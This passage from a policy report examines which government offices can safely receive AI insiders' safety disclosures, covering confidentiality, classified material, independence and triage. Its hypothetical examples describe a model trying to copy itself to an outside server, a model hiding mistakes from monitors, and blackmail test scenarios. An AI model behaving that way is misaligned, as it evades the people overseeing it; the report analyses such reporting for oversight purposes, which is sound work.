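Cal OES has a stricter duty for reports about companies' internal use of their models. It must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and to protect the reports from unauthorized access. SB 53 sets no matching rule for the Attorney General's office. That office seems to need one more, since an insider may send it raw logs, while a company's lawyers will have carefully edited the quarterly summary that goes to Cal OES.

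Before passing a report to another part of government, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act doesn't require the office to remove dangerous passages or encrypt anything, so it could consider these risks and still email the whole report. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets a stricter rule for the Attorney General's yearly report, which must leave out anything that would compromise those interests or a covered employee's confidentiality.

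Hotline callers get temporary confidentiality, which is the main exception to LawAI's finding that California's external channels guarantee none. An insider who instead emailed 40 pages of logs to the Attorney General's office would have no such promise. She could use the hotline to ask how the office wants to receive documents before sending any.

Cal OES invites companies and the public to submit reports "confidentially" through what its California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes as a secure portal. For members of the public, confidentiality rests on the office's assurance, which is weaker protection than a statutory duty. In a lawsuit, California can often refuse to name a confidential informer, but this privilege covers only people who report a suspected violation of law.

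### CAISI and its federal partners

CAISI leads the government's "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST, so an insider's message to the center may not arrive on a classified system. Much of the center's access to classified work comes through partners. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten Energy Department laboratories among the founding members, along with the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and other parts of the Defense Department, and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

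More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests together and jointly assess nuclear, biological, cyber and other risks. A physicist at a weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct, while CAISI's staff know how to get the model to answer. An attorney general would have great difficulty finding such physicists, and couldn't lawfully show most of them the answer without the government's help.

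CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, support testing in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The center doesn't appear to publish how many of its staff hold clearances, but some almost certainly do, because leading this work without them would be hard.

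The center also has experience with material that is hazardous but unclassified. It worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and the best scored roughly 67%. Models often identified a question as one that might be dangerous but answered it anyway.

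Scale keeps the test questions secret partly because a model trained on a test can score well without having the ability it measures. So an insider who leaks a full set of questions could ruin the test for everyone who relies on it, as well as help someone with bad intentions.

CAISI now has a smaller role than the NSA in classified cyber tests. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only has to be consulted. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

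Outsiders can see very little of this. In *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), CBS News reported in September that the White House had finalized the framework in August but not published it. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models.

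This secrecy protects hazardous details, but it makes it harder for an insider to decide whether to report a concern. She may not know whether the government has already tested the model that worries her, and a CAISI employee who does know may be unable to tell her. She might stay silent because she assumes the NSA has seen the problem, when the company gave the agency a different version of the model.

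### UK AISI

The lowest level of British vetting, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, checks identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check looks for links to terrorism. Security Check clearance allows regular access to documents marked SECRET, and Developed Vetting allows frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET ones.

In its job advertisements, UK AISI has required the baseline check, strongly preferred candidates who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check, and asked for higher clearance only for some roles. An insider therefore can't assume that the researcher who answers her email is cleared to read secret material, even if a colleague is.

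The institute has had ties to the intelligence agencies from the start. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it announced that the institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and other national security bodies. These connections should help the institute quickly find an expert cleared to see a British secret.

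A British security clearance doesn't allow an American employee to send its holder US classified information. The two governments share a great deal of classified information, but through official channels, and only the US government can authorize the release of its own. An employee who sent US classified test results to UK AISI on her own could face prosecution in the United States, even if the recipient had the highest British clearance. If she thinks UK AISI should see the results, she has to persuade a cleared American official to send them.

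### Taking in a report safely

Few of the safeguards described so far specify what an employee should do when a dangerous file arrives. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, urged California to consider a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for receiving, processing and sharing them. They argued that companies would benefit too, since a careful office is less likely to leak trade secrets to competitors. They warned that without such procedures there might be no clear chain of command for handling the information. SB 53 opened the existing hotline to covered employees but didn't adopt the rest of their proposal.

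A careful office would first ask for a short description with no attachments. One trained person would work out which kinds of sensitive content were involved before anyone opened a file. If that person saw any sign of classified material, they would stop and call the agency that owned it. The office could accept hazardous logs by hand on an encrypted drive and keep them on a computer with no internet connection, with a short list of permitted readers and a record of who had opened them. It could keep the dangerous passages in a sealed annex so that lawyers could work on the rest of the case normally.

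Much of this is cheap, and none of it requires a security clearance. A state office could also borrow the federal government's standards for its own sensitive but unclassified documents. NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) gives procedures for checking whether an organization meets those standards. Someone who reads only the summary can't spot a mistake in the sealed annex, so at least one person on the permitted list has to understand the science.

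### A log about a pathogen

Suppose a biologist who is a covered employee at a California developer has just run a trial of a new model. Sixty volunteers with no laboratory training had to plan work with a dangerous pathogen, half using the model and half using a search engine. Specialists judged 18 of the 30 plans made with the model to be workable, compared with 6 of the 30 made with the search engine. The company ran the trial alone, so the logs are unclassified, and it intends to release the model in three weeks.

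Her first message to the California Attorney General could fit on a page. She could safely give the company's name, the model version, the release date and the two results in general terms, and say which colleagues know and where the records are. The lawyers can understand that 60% is much higher than 20% without knowing the pathogen's name. She should also point out any public statement by the company that the trial contradicts, because that would give the lawyers a possible violation to investigate.

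CAISI's staff could use more detail about the method. NIST is taking comments until February 22 on the center's draft guidance about this type of test, so someone there should know what to ask. She could tell them how the company chose the volunteers, how the specialists scored the plans, whether the model's safeguards were on and how often it refused. These details help the staff judge the result and don't include hazardous biological information.

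She should hold back the model's answers, the volunteers' plans and any wording that got past the safeguards until an office has arranged a secure way to receive them. The specialists' comments may be the most dangerous part of the file, because they show a reader which mistakes to correct. She should also leave out the volunteers' names and anything the company's lawyers wrote.

An investigator will want to secure a clean copy of the logs on the first day, which conflicts with holding them back. If the discloser already has a lawful copy, she could hand it over in person on an encrypted drive, and the office could seal it until a specialist was ready. Otherwise, she would do better to leave the logs where they are and tell the Attorney General's staff exactly what to ask for. They could order the company to preserve the records, but that would alert it.

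If the company had run the trial with a national laboratory and the government had classified the results as Secret, the biologist would hold a clearance and would have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Sending the same one-page summary to the California Attorney General could then be a crime, because removing the pathogen's name doesn't declassify the numbers. The trial's existence might also be classified. Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and she could challenge the decision, but she would have to treat the results as classified unless her challenge succeeded.

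CAISI's ordinary email would be no safer. She would need to use a system approved for Secret material to reach a cleared CAISI employee with an official reason to see the trial. If the center had no part in the project, the Department of Energy's inspector general would be a surer choice. That office takes complaints about the department's laboratories, has cleared investigators and can subpoena documents, so it also fits SB 53's phrase "federal authority" better than CAISI does.

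Her legal protection would also be weaker. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the company's agreement with the laboratory allowed staff to discuss the trial only with named offices, a court might decide that the act didn't protect her if she told anyone else. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A federal law protects contractors' employees who report certain dangers to an inspector general, but a joint research agreement may not make her company a contractor. That law also doesn't authorize her to show classified material to people who aren't cleared for it.

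Executive Order 13549 preserves an agency head's power to disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency that poses an imminent threat to life. The Secretary of Energy could use this power to brief Bonta's staff, but the biologist couldn't. Unless the Secretary did so, the biologist could safely tell them only unclassified facts that revealed nothing about the trial, and those might not be enough for them to act before the release.

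## Independence from AI companies and from politicians

An office with the right staff and powers may still be reluctant to act on an insider's report, because its other work depends on the company's goodwill or because its head answers to a politician who wants the industry left alone. Either problem can occur alone. An evaluator who tests models by invitation may not want to upset the companies that invite her, even if she feels no political pressure. A prosecutor who does not depend on those companies may still drop a case because the President dislikes it.

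| Office | Who picks and can remove its head | Independence from AI companies | Independence from the government of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Voters elect and can recall them, and the Legislature can impeach them | Good, apart from campaign money | Good |
| US Attorney General | The President nominates and can dismiss them, and the Senate confirms them | Fair | Poor |
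| Cal OES | The governor appoints and can dismiss them, and the state Senate confirms them | Good | Poor |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department, recently with White House involvement | Poor | Poor |
| UK AISI | A government department, under civil service rules | Poor | Fair |

Cal OES risks little by annoying AI companies, because the law requires them to report to it. But its director depends on the governor, and governors have their own views on the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in 2024 after many companies and investors opposed it. A new governor takes office in January 2027 and could replace the director.

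### State attorneys general

Californians elect an attorney general every four years and can re-elect them once. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Rob Bonta in 2021 to fill a vacancy but has never had the power to fire him, and Bonta won a full term in 2022. The governor and the Legislature control the office's budget, so they can keep the office short of technologists, as happened with SB 69, but they can't take the attorney general off a case.

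AI companies can try to influence who becomes attorney general. In California, each donor can give a candidate for attorney general up to $9,800 per election, but independent groups can spend as much as they like. Meta announced in August 2025 that it would put tens of millions of dollars into California's state elections. The same month, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Most of this money seems to be aimed at legislators, but an attorney general who plans to run for office again will have noticed it.

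Companies also give to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations, which can accept corporate donations of any size. In 2014 Eric Lipton of *The New York Times* described how lobbyists used such donations and conferences at expensive resorts to persuade attorneys general to drop or soften investigations of their clients. Most large donations are public, so an insider can at least look up who has funded her attorney general, but she would find it much harder to learn what her employer has discussed with CAISI.

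Many attorneys general want higher office. Earl Warren, Pat Brown and Jerry Brown went from attorney general of California to governor, and Kamala Harris went from the same job to the Senate and then the vice presidency. It is hard to say how this ambition affects the way an attorney general handles a report about an AI company. Someone planning to run for governor of California will want donations from people who got rich from AI, but may also want to be known for standing up to the companies.

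Critics often accuse elected attorneys general of picking cases that please voters. By that standard, a case about chatbots that harm children is more attractive than one about nine escape attempts in a sealed test environment, which voters have not heard of. The timing of the OpenAI case only partly supports the accusation. Bonta announced his investigation and served his subpoena in the weeks before the election of November 3, 2026, when his office was on the ballot, but he sued 13 days after the election.

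Courts protect companies from an overeager attorney general much better than they protect insiders from one who ignores their reports. Defenders of elected attorneys general point out that courts test every case, so a judge will dismiss the suit against OpenAI if the law doesn't support it, no matter how popular it is. But judges only see the cases that an attorney general brings. If Bonta's office ignored an insider's report, the insider could hardly ask a court to make him sue, and nobody else can seek penalties under SB 53.

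The federal government has no authority over what a state attorney general investigates, though it can put pressure on one. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged New York's attorney general, Letitia James, with bank fraud after President Trump publicly pressed for her prosecution. A judge dismissed the case the next month because the prosecutor was serving unlawfully. James kept her job throughout, whereas a federal official in her position would probably have lost it.

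### The US Attorney General

Since Watergate, presidents have mostly stayed out of individual cases at the Department of Justice. This practice is based on custom and internal policy, so a president can still discuss a case with the US Attorney General. CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws* identifies Todd Blanche, one of Trump's former defense lawyers, as acting attorney general in July 2026.

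A disclosure to the Justice Department about a frontier model might also reach the White House quickly. In November 2026 the department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the group is also the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Giving one group both jobs makes sense if the aim is a consistent federal policy, but an insider whose report would embarrass the White House has reason to prefer that different people handle enforcement and contact with the White House.

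The department has also taken the industry's side against the states. In December 2025, Trump ordered the US Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States were nonetheless increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In a further proposal in July, the administration singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

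In August, the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images of people. As of August 20, a federal judge was still considering whether to block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). An xAI employee with something to report might reasonably look for another office to take it to, although this support doesn't mean that prosecutors would ignore a crime at xAI, and the lawyers involved would probably be different.

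These disputes concern discrimination and sexual images, but the larger campaign could also affect whistleblowers. Bonta told Reuters that he opposes giving Congress exclusive authority over AI because it has been deadlocked on AI and data protection. If Congress took that authority and displaced SB 53, a covered employee could lose her protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it has little to do with AI.

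### CAISI

CAISI belongs to a department whose job is to help American business. Its parent agency, NIST, "promotes U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", according to the Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The center's measurements can still be honest. NIST has had industrial customers since 1901, and engineers worldwide trust its work because companies also need accurate measurements. But a conflict arises when an accurate measurement would delay a product that the department wants on sale.

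The center's instructions have moved closer to the industry's interests since 2025. According to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the center's change of name that year shifted the emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation. Its listed duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and NIST also expects it to help ensure American dominance of international standards. An employee who reports an American company to the center is giving it information that a foreign regulator could use to justify the kind of rule the center is supposed to oppose.

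The center's name changed a second time because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". He ordered agencies to adopt it in September 2026 and has called people who don't use it "the enemy", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Some agencies still write "AI". The name matters to an insider mainly as a sign of how directly the President influences the center.

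Changes of director are a more serious sign. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and replaced him within days. A department official said only that it had "decided to move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic.

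His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always temporary, and the department said it expected to name a new director within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). As of November 8 it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in. An acting director who also runs a large agency has less time to protect the center from pressure, and an insider can't easily tell who will be reading her report in three months.

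The White House has become more directly involved in running the center. Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it around April, and the administration later planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays an account in The Information, gives the official reason for the plan, poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and quotes no critics. Two former government officials told the Associated Press about a looser arrangement, in which the center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

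*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, describes a disagreement over the arrangement. Critics worry that the center might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the President could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. An office close to the White House would probably act faster on a report of a security hole that everyone wants fixed, but it might not act at all on a report that an important company should delay its main product.

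Outsiders have few ways to check which of these is happening. In August, Congress began asking why the center's reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. NIST still publishes the center's draft guidance, so the AP slightly overstated the change when it reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Quartz (2026) reports that the center also removed the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite agreeing in September to a deal over the group's records lawsuit.

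Congress, not the companies, funds the center. It provides $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget by the AP's count. The center still depends on the companies for permission to test their unreleased models, which it can't buy. The AP contrasts this with the US road safety agency, which can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it.

AI companies seem to like this arrangement. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the center, and CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the emphasis on voluntary testing when the center took its second name. They support the center partly because its testers find real flaws, and probably also because a company can stop taking part.

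### The federal dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that organizations doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* compares this wider ban to those Congress imposed on foreign companies such as Huawei, and argues that the department lacked authority to impose it.

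Anthropic challenged the designation in court. The Center for AI Safety cites an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare suggesting that the department was making questionable use of a power meant for foreign adversaries, not contract disputes. At the time, no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced an equivalent sanction.

The Commerce Department also had a dispute with Anthropic. The Ukrainian news article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that an export control directive in June effectively forced the company to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. More than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to release the technology, citing foreign competition and the need to find and patch security holes (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). The department lifted the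 restrictions later that month, when Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans.

Suppose an Anthropic employee finds that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes from its monitors. CAISI's staff would understand the problem, but they work for the department that took her employer's models off the market in June. She may want only a delay and another month of tests, but officials who were already angry with the company might use her report to justify a much wider ban, or leak it during an unrelated lawsuit.

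An office that dislikes a company has no wish to protect it, so some insiders might see the hostility as an advantage. But hostile officials are also likely to exaggerate, and the company could then dismiss a careful report as politics. Emil Michael, who is in charge of designing the federal process for companies' incident reports, publicly attacked Anthropic's chief executive during the Pentagon dispute. That gives Anthropic's managers a reason to be less candid with the government, which makes an employee's disclosure more valuable but also more awkward.

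An employee at a company on good terms with the administration has the opposite worry, that nothing will happen. Either employee could go to the California Attorney General, whose office took no part in the federal quarrel. If the concern is about a federal crime or involves classified material, the employee has to deal with a federal office anyway. An inspector general, who has some legal protection from the head of the department, would then usually be a better choice than an official who reports to the White House.

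### UK AISI

British ministers created UK AISI without an act of Parliament, so they can redirect, rename or close it without one. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would concentrate on security and no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The change excluded few of the risks that an insider at a frontier developer is likely to report, but it shows how easily a minister could remove a subject from the institute's work.

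The institute's staff are better protected than its remit. Most are civil servants, whom the government must hire on merit and who must serve ministers of any party impartially. The White House reportedly removed Burns because of a past employer, and a minister would find it hard to do the same to a research director at the institute. This is the main reason the institute scores better than CAISI on independence from the government of the day.

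The institute is no more independent of companies. On the day the government renamed it, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic that covered, among other things, the use of the company's models in public services. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 and another with Google DeepMind that December. The OpenAI agreement covers possible investment in British data centers, government use of the company's models, and more sharing of technical information with the institute. The department that employs the people who test OpenAI's models therefore also hopes for the company's investment.

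None of this proves that anyone has softened a result, and the institute regularly publishes ways to bypass the safeguards on these companies' models. But it is easier to publish a flaw that a company has had time to fix than to tell a minister, the week before a data center announcement, that the company should delay a model.

### Staff who move between government and AI companies

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that make them. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and, before that, OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance work. Ian Hogarth, its first chair, was a technology investor who agreed when he took the job to sell his personal stakes in companies building frontier models.

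People also move from government to AI companies. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, oversaw its early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving in early 2025. She joined Anthropic later that year. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

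California has the same problem on a smaller scale. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who helped lead the Governor's report on frontier AI, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the 2026 guide to SB 53, has joined OpenAI (*Trust but Verify*). Fewer people move between attorneys general's offices and AI companies, mostly because the offices employ few people whom the companies want to hire. But their lawyers often leave for firms that defend large companies, and AI companies may also make offers to Bonta's new technologists.

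The case of Burns shows the drawback of ruling out people who have worked at even one AI company. An insider should worry more about who might recognize her. The evaluator who reads her logs may have worked with her manager, or may be applying for a job on her team. Before giving her name, she could tell the office which company she works for and ask for a reader with no recent ties to it. Because the field is so small, the office might need a few days to find one.

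### Would receiving disclosures cost an institute its access?

There is a serious argument that a testing institute should refuse insiders' disclosures altogether. CAISI and UK AISI see unreleased models because companies let them. Suppose one of them asked the San Francisco researcher's company for an extra test of whether its model would copy itself, and the company later learned that an employee had prompted the request. Its lawyers might treat every later technical question as part of an investigation. They could tell engineers to give only written answers, delay handing over models or let the agreement lapse. The institute could then miss more dangers than the disclosure had revealed.

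Companies that let an AI safety institute test their models already accept the risk of bad news, since the institute might discover a model's escape attempts by itself. But a disclosure can also reveal what managers knew and what they decided to do about it, which a test can't show and which could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company could sensibly welcome an institute that looks for flaws in its model, yet refuse it access if it also collects complaints about the company's executives.

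The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant and also takes confidential safety complaints from plant workers. The inspectors see plant staff daily and depend on them for a lot of routine information. Plants have not shut the inspectors out in response to the complaints, because a plant that did so could lose its license to operate. CAISI and UK AISI have no license to take away, so the commission's experience is weak evidence about what would happen to them.

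The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience suggests that compulsory access doesn't guarantee independence. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, found that the plant was routinely moving all of a reactor's fuel into its cooling pool at once, which its license didn't allow. He then discovered that the commission's staff had known about the practice for years and had grown used to it, although they had the power to stop it.

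The closest nuclear equivalent of CAISI may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors rely on candor and keep their findings on each plant private. For years it criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute had much more influence after the shutdown, when it pressed the owner's board to replace the managers.

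In aviation, pilots can report safety problems to an organization separate from the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration started a confidential reporting program in 1975, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details before sharing what they learn, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The program has received roughly two million reports. In Britain, a charitable trust independent of the aviation regulator runs a similar program.

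NASA's reporting program for pilots shows that an office without enforcement powers can take confidential reports in a field where companies also have to cooperate with inspectors. But most of those reports concern a pilot's own mistake or a confusing runway sign. The Federal Aviation Administration has a separate whistleblower program for accusations that an airline's managers knowingly took a risk. CAISI also has no penalties to waive, so it can't offer AI engineers the waiver that pilots can get for reporting to NASA.

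The access argument is therefore a reason to keep disclosures from the people who arrange tests, but a weak reason for an institute to refuse disclosures altogether. One official could receive the insider's report and give the testers only a technical question to add to their next routine evaluation. The hardest part of aviation's system to copy is its size. An anonymized near-miss report could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but a question about 200 particular test runs might reveal that the source belongs to a team of five.

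## What happens when a report reaches an office that cannot assess it

An office that doesn't understand an insider's report can close the file, open an investigation, leave the report until someone has time, or ask the company to explain it. Any of these can go badly, and insiders who expect that may never report.

### Dismissing good reports and pursuing weak ones

In the San Francisco researcher's logs, the model tried to copy itself to an outside server in nine of 200 test runs. A lawyer who read the logs quickly might be reassured that it behaved properly in the other 95.5%. Someone who runs such tests would want to know how often the company means to use the model, because at 10,000 similar tasks a day, the same rate would mean about 450 attempts daily. The rate outside the test might be much lower, but an office that closed the file would find out only if something went wrong.

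A weak report can look more serious than a strong one. Suppose an engineer sends the office a transcript in which a model threatens to blackmail an executive. Developers often write such scenarios to test what a model does when it has a motive and an opportunity. A company that runs the test and corrects the behavior is doing its job. An evaluator would ask who wrote the scenario. An office that didn't ask could spend months on a subpoena and then be slower to believe the next insider, and the company would have a reason to run fewer honest tests.

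The two mistakes tend to go together, because a reader who can't follow the evidence has to rely on how alarming the words sound.

### Waiting in a queue

Reports can face a long queue at an office that receives many of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sift them, which would give each person two or three new tips every working day.

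Insiders at AI companies will send few reports. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports these insiders. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, he guessed that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the gravest problems, and that the number who speak up publicly might be in the dozens. An office could read dozens of reports carefully, but they may arrive among thousands of complaints from the public about chatbots, and picking them out takes some of the same skill as assessing them.

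Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that agencies have fixed deadlines for replying to insiders. They cite the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgment within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. Such deadlines are much better than silence, but a company planning to release a model in three weeks would have done so long before the feedback was due.

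### Asking the company to explain

An office without its own experts can easily find some at the company. But if a report mentions nine escape attempts, asking the company about them would point to the few employees who know that number as possible sources.

Even a vaguer question could help the company identify who made the report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with those records and work out which employees had seen the information. A company could check an attorney general's letter against its records in the same way.

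The office may learn little from exposing the researcher. The company might reply that its automatic grader had mistaken ordinary file transfers for escape attempts. That could be true, but an office unable to assess the logs would have no way to check it.

Federal officials have a similar problem. A survey of 111 national security experts found that the government cannot verify AI companies' claims (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The experts also worried that relying on the industry's expertise leaves the government open to capture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* shows that many of them had worked in the departments concerned, so they probably knew the weakness firsthand.

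### Insiders who expect nothing to happen

Unsent reports are the hardest failure to measure because they leave no record, but an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies provides some evidence. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

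The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) ran the survey in 2025, according to its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI shared a separate link for each company through its network, also put out a public call, and collected no names. The survey was still open when The Cognitive Revolution released Koch's interview that August.

AIWI doesn't appear to have published the number of respondents. (The 170 people Koch mentions in the interview were governance researchers he had consulted.) Koch said 55% of respondents didn't know their company's whistleblowing policy existed, and even with rounding, that percentage requires at least 11 people. If only 11 answered, and they were a random sample of frontier employees, their unanimity would still be compatible with a true share of doubters as low as about 76%, since all 11 would then be doubters about 5% of the time (0.76^11 ≈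 0.05).

The survey respondents weren't a random sample. People who hear about a survey through a whistleblower charity and choose to answer it probably distrust official channels more than their colleagues do. The question also combined two doubts, whether officials would understand a report and whether they would act on it, so a respondent with either doubt would have given the same answer. The early answers, at least, came before California passed SB 53 and before its Attorney General announced that he would hire AI specialists.

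The survey is therefore fair evidence that some well-placed insiders had little faith in the government in 2025. It can't show how common that view was, or whether those insiders would trust CAISI more than an attorney general. A newer survey, developed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative with Coventry University, may do better. It includes questions to catch people who don't work at AI companies, but no results seem to be out yet.

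Whistleblowers in other industries had similar doubts. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. In at least 12, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act. In five they had no such doubt, and the evidence was unclear for the other 13. All 30 reported, so doubt doesn't always keep people quiet, but a sample that includes only people who reported can't show how often it does.

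Ganz and Koch write in their guide that the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will be done. Beri and Baker's figures don't support ranking it first, since at least 13 of the 30 people feared retaliation and at least 14 feared losing social standing. A more skilled government office would not reduce either fear.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept their concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection. Sayidali et al. point out that almost nobody can prove otherwise, which is a warning to the remaining employees.

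Some insiders talk to reporters instead of the government. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources. A count of published stories can't show whether insiders prefer the press, because it leaves out confidential disclosures to government offices. Anyone who went to a reporter because reporting to the government seemed hopeless gave up the protection that SB 53 offers for telling the Attorney General.

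### An invented example with 100 reports

An invented example illustrates how skill and legal power trade off. Suppose insiders send 100 reports, 10 of which describe serious dangers. A skilled office recognizes nine of the 10 and wrongly escalates nine of the other 90. An unskilled office recognizes five and wrongly escalates 27. The unskilled office has strong legal powers, so it gets a remedy in 80% of the serious cases it recognizes. The skilled office can only ask companies to change, and succeeds in 30% of those it recognizes.

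| Who handles the reports | Serious reports recognized | Weak reports escalated | Dangers remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled office with strong powers | 5 | 27 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| Skilled office with weak powers | 9 | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Skilled office that passes cases to the powerful one | 9 | 9 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, if none is lost on the way |

On these figures, the powerful office does better than the skilled one even though it misses half of the serious reports. The two together do much better than either alone, provided that referrals get through. Officials may forget a referral, delay it or decide that it belongs to someone else. If a share *s* of referrals gets through, the pair remedies 7.2 × *s* dangers, which is more than the powerful office's four when *s* is above 4 ÷ 7.2, or about 56%.

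The 80% success rate cancels out of this threshold because the same lawyers handle the cases either way. That leaves 5 ÷ 9, the ratio of the serious reports that each office recognizes. Changing some other assumptions moves the threshold a lot.

| Change to the invented figures | Share of referrals that must survive |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The unskilled office recognizes two serious reports | 22% |
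| The unskilled office recognizes eight serious reports | 89% |
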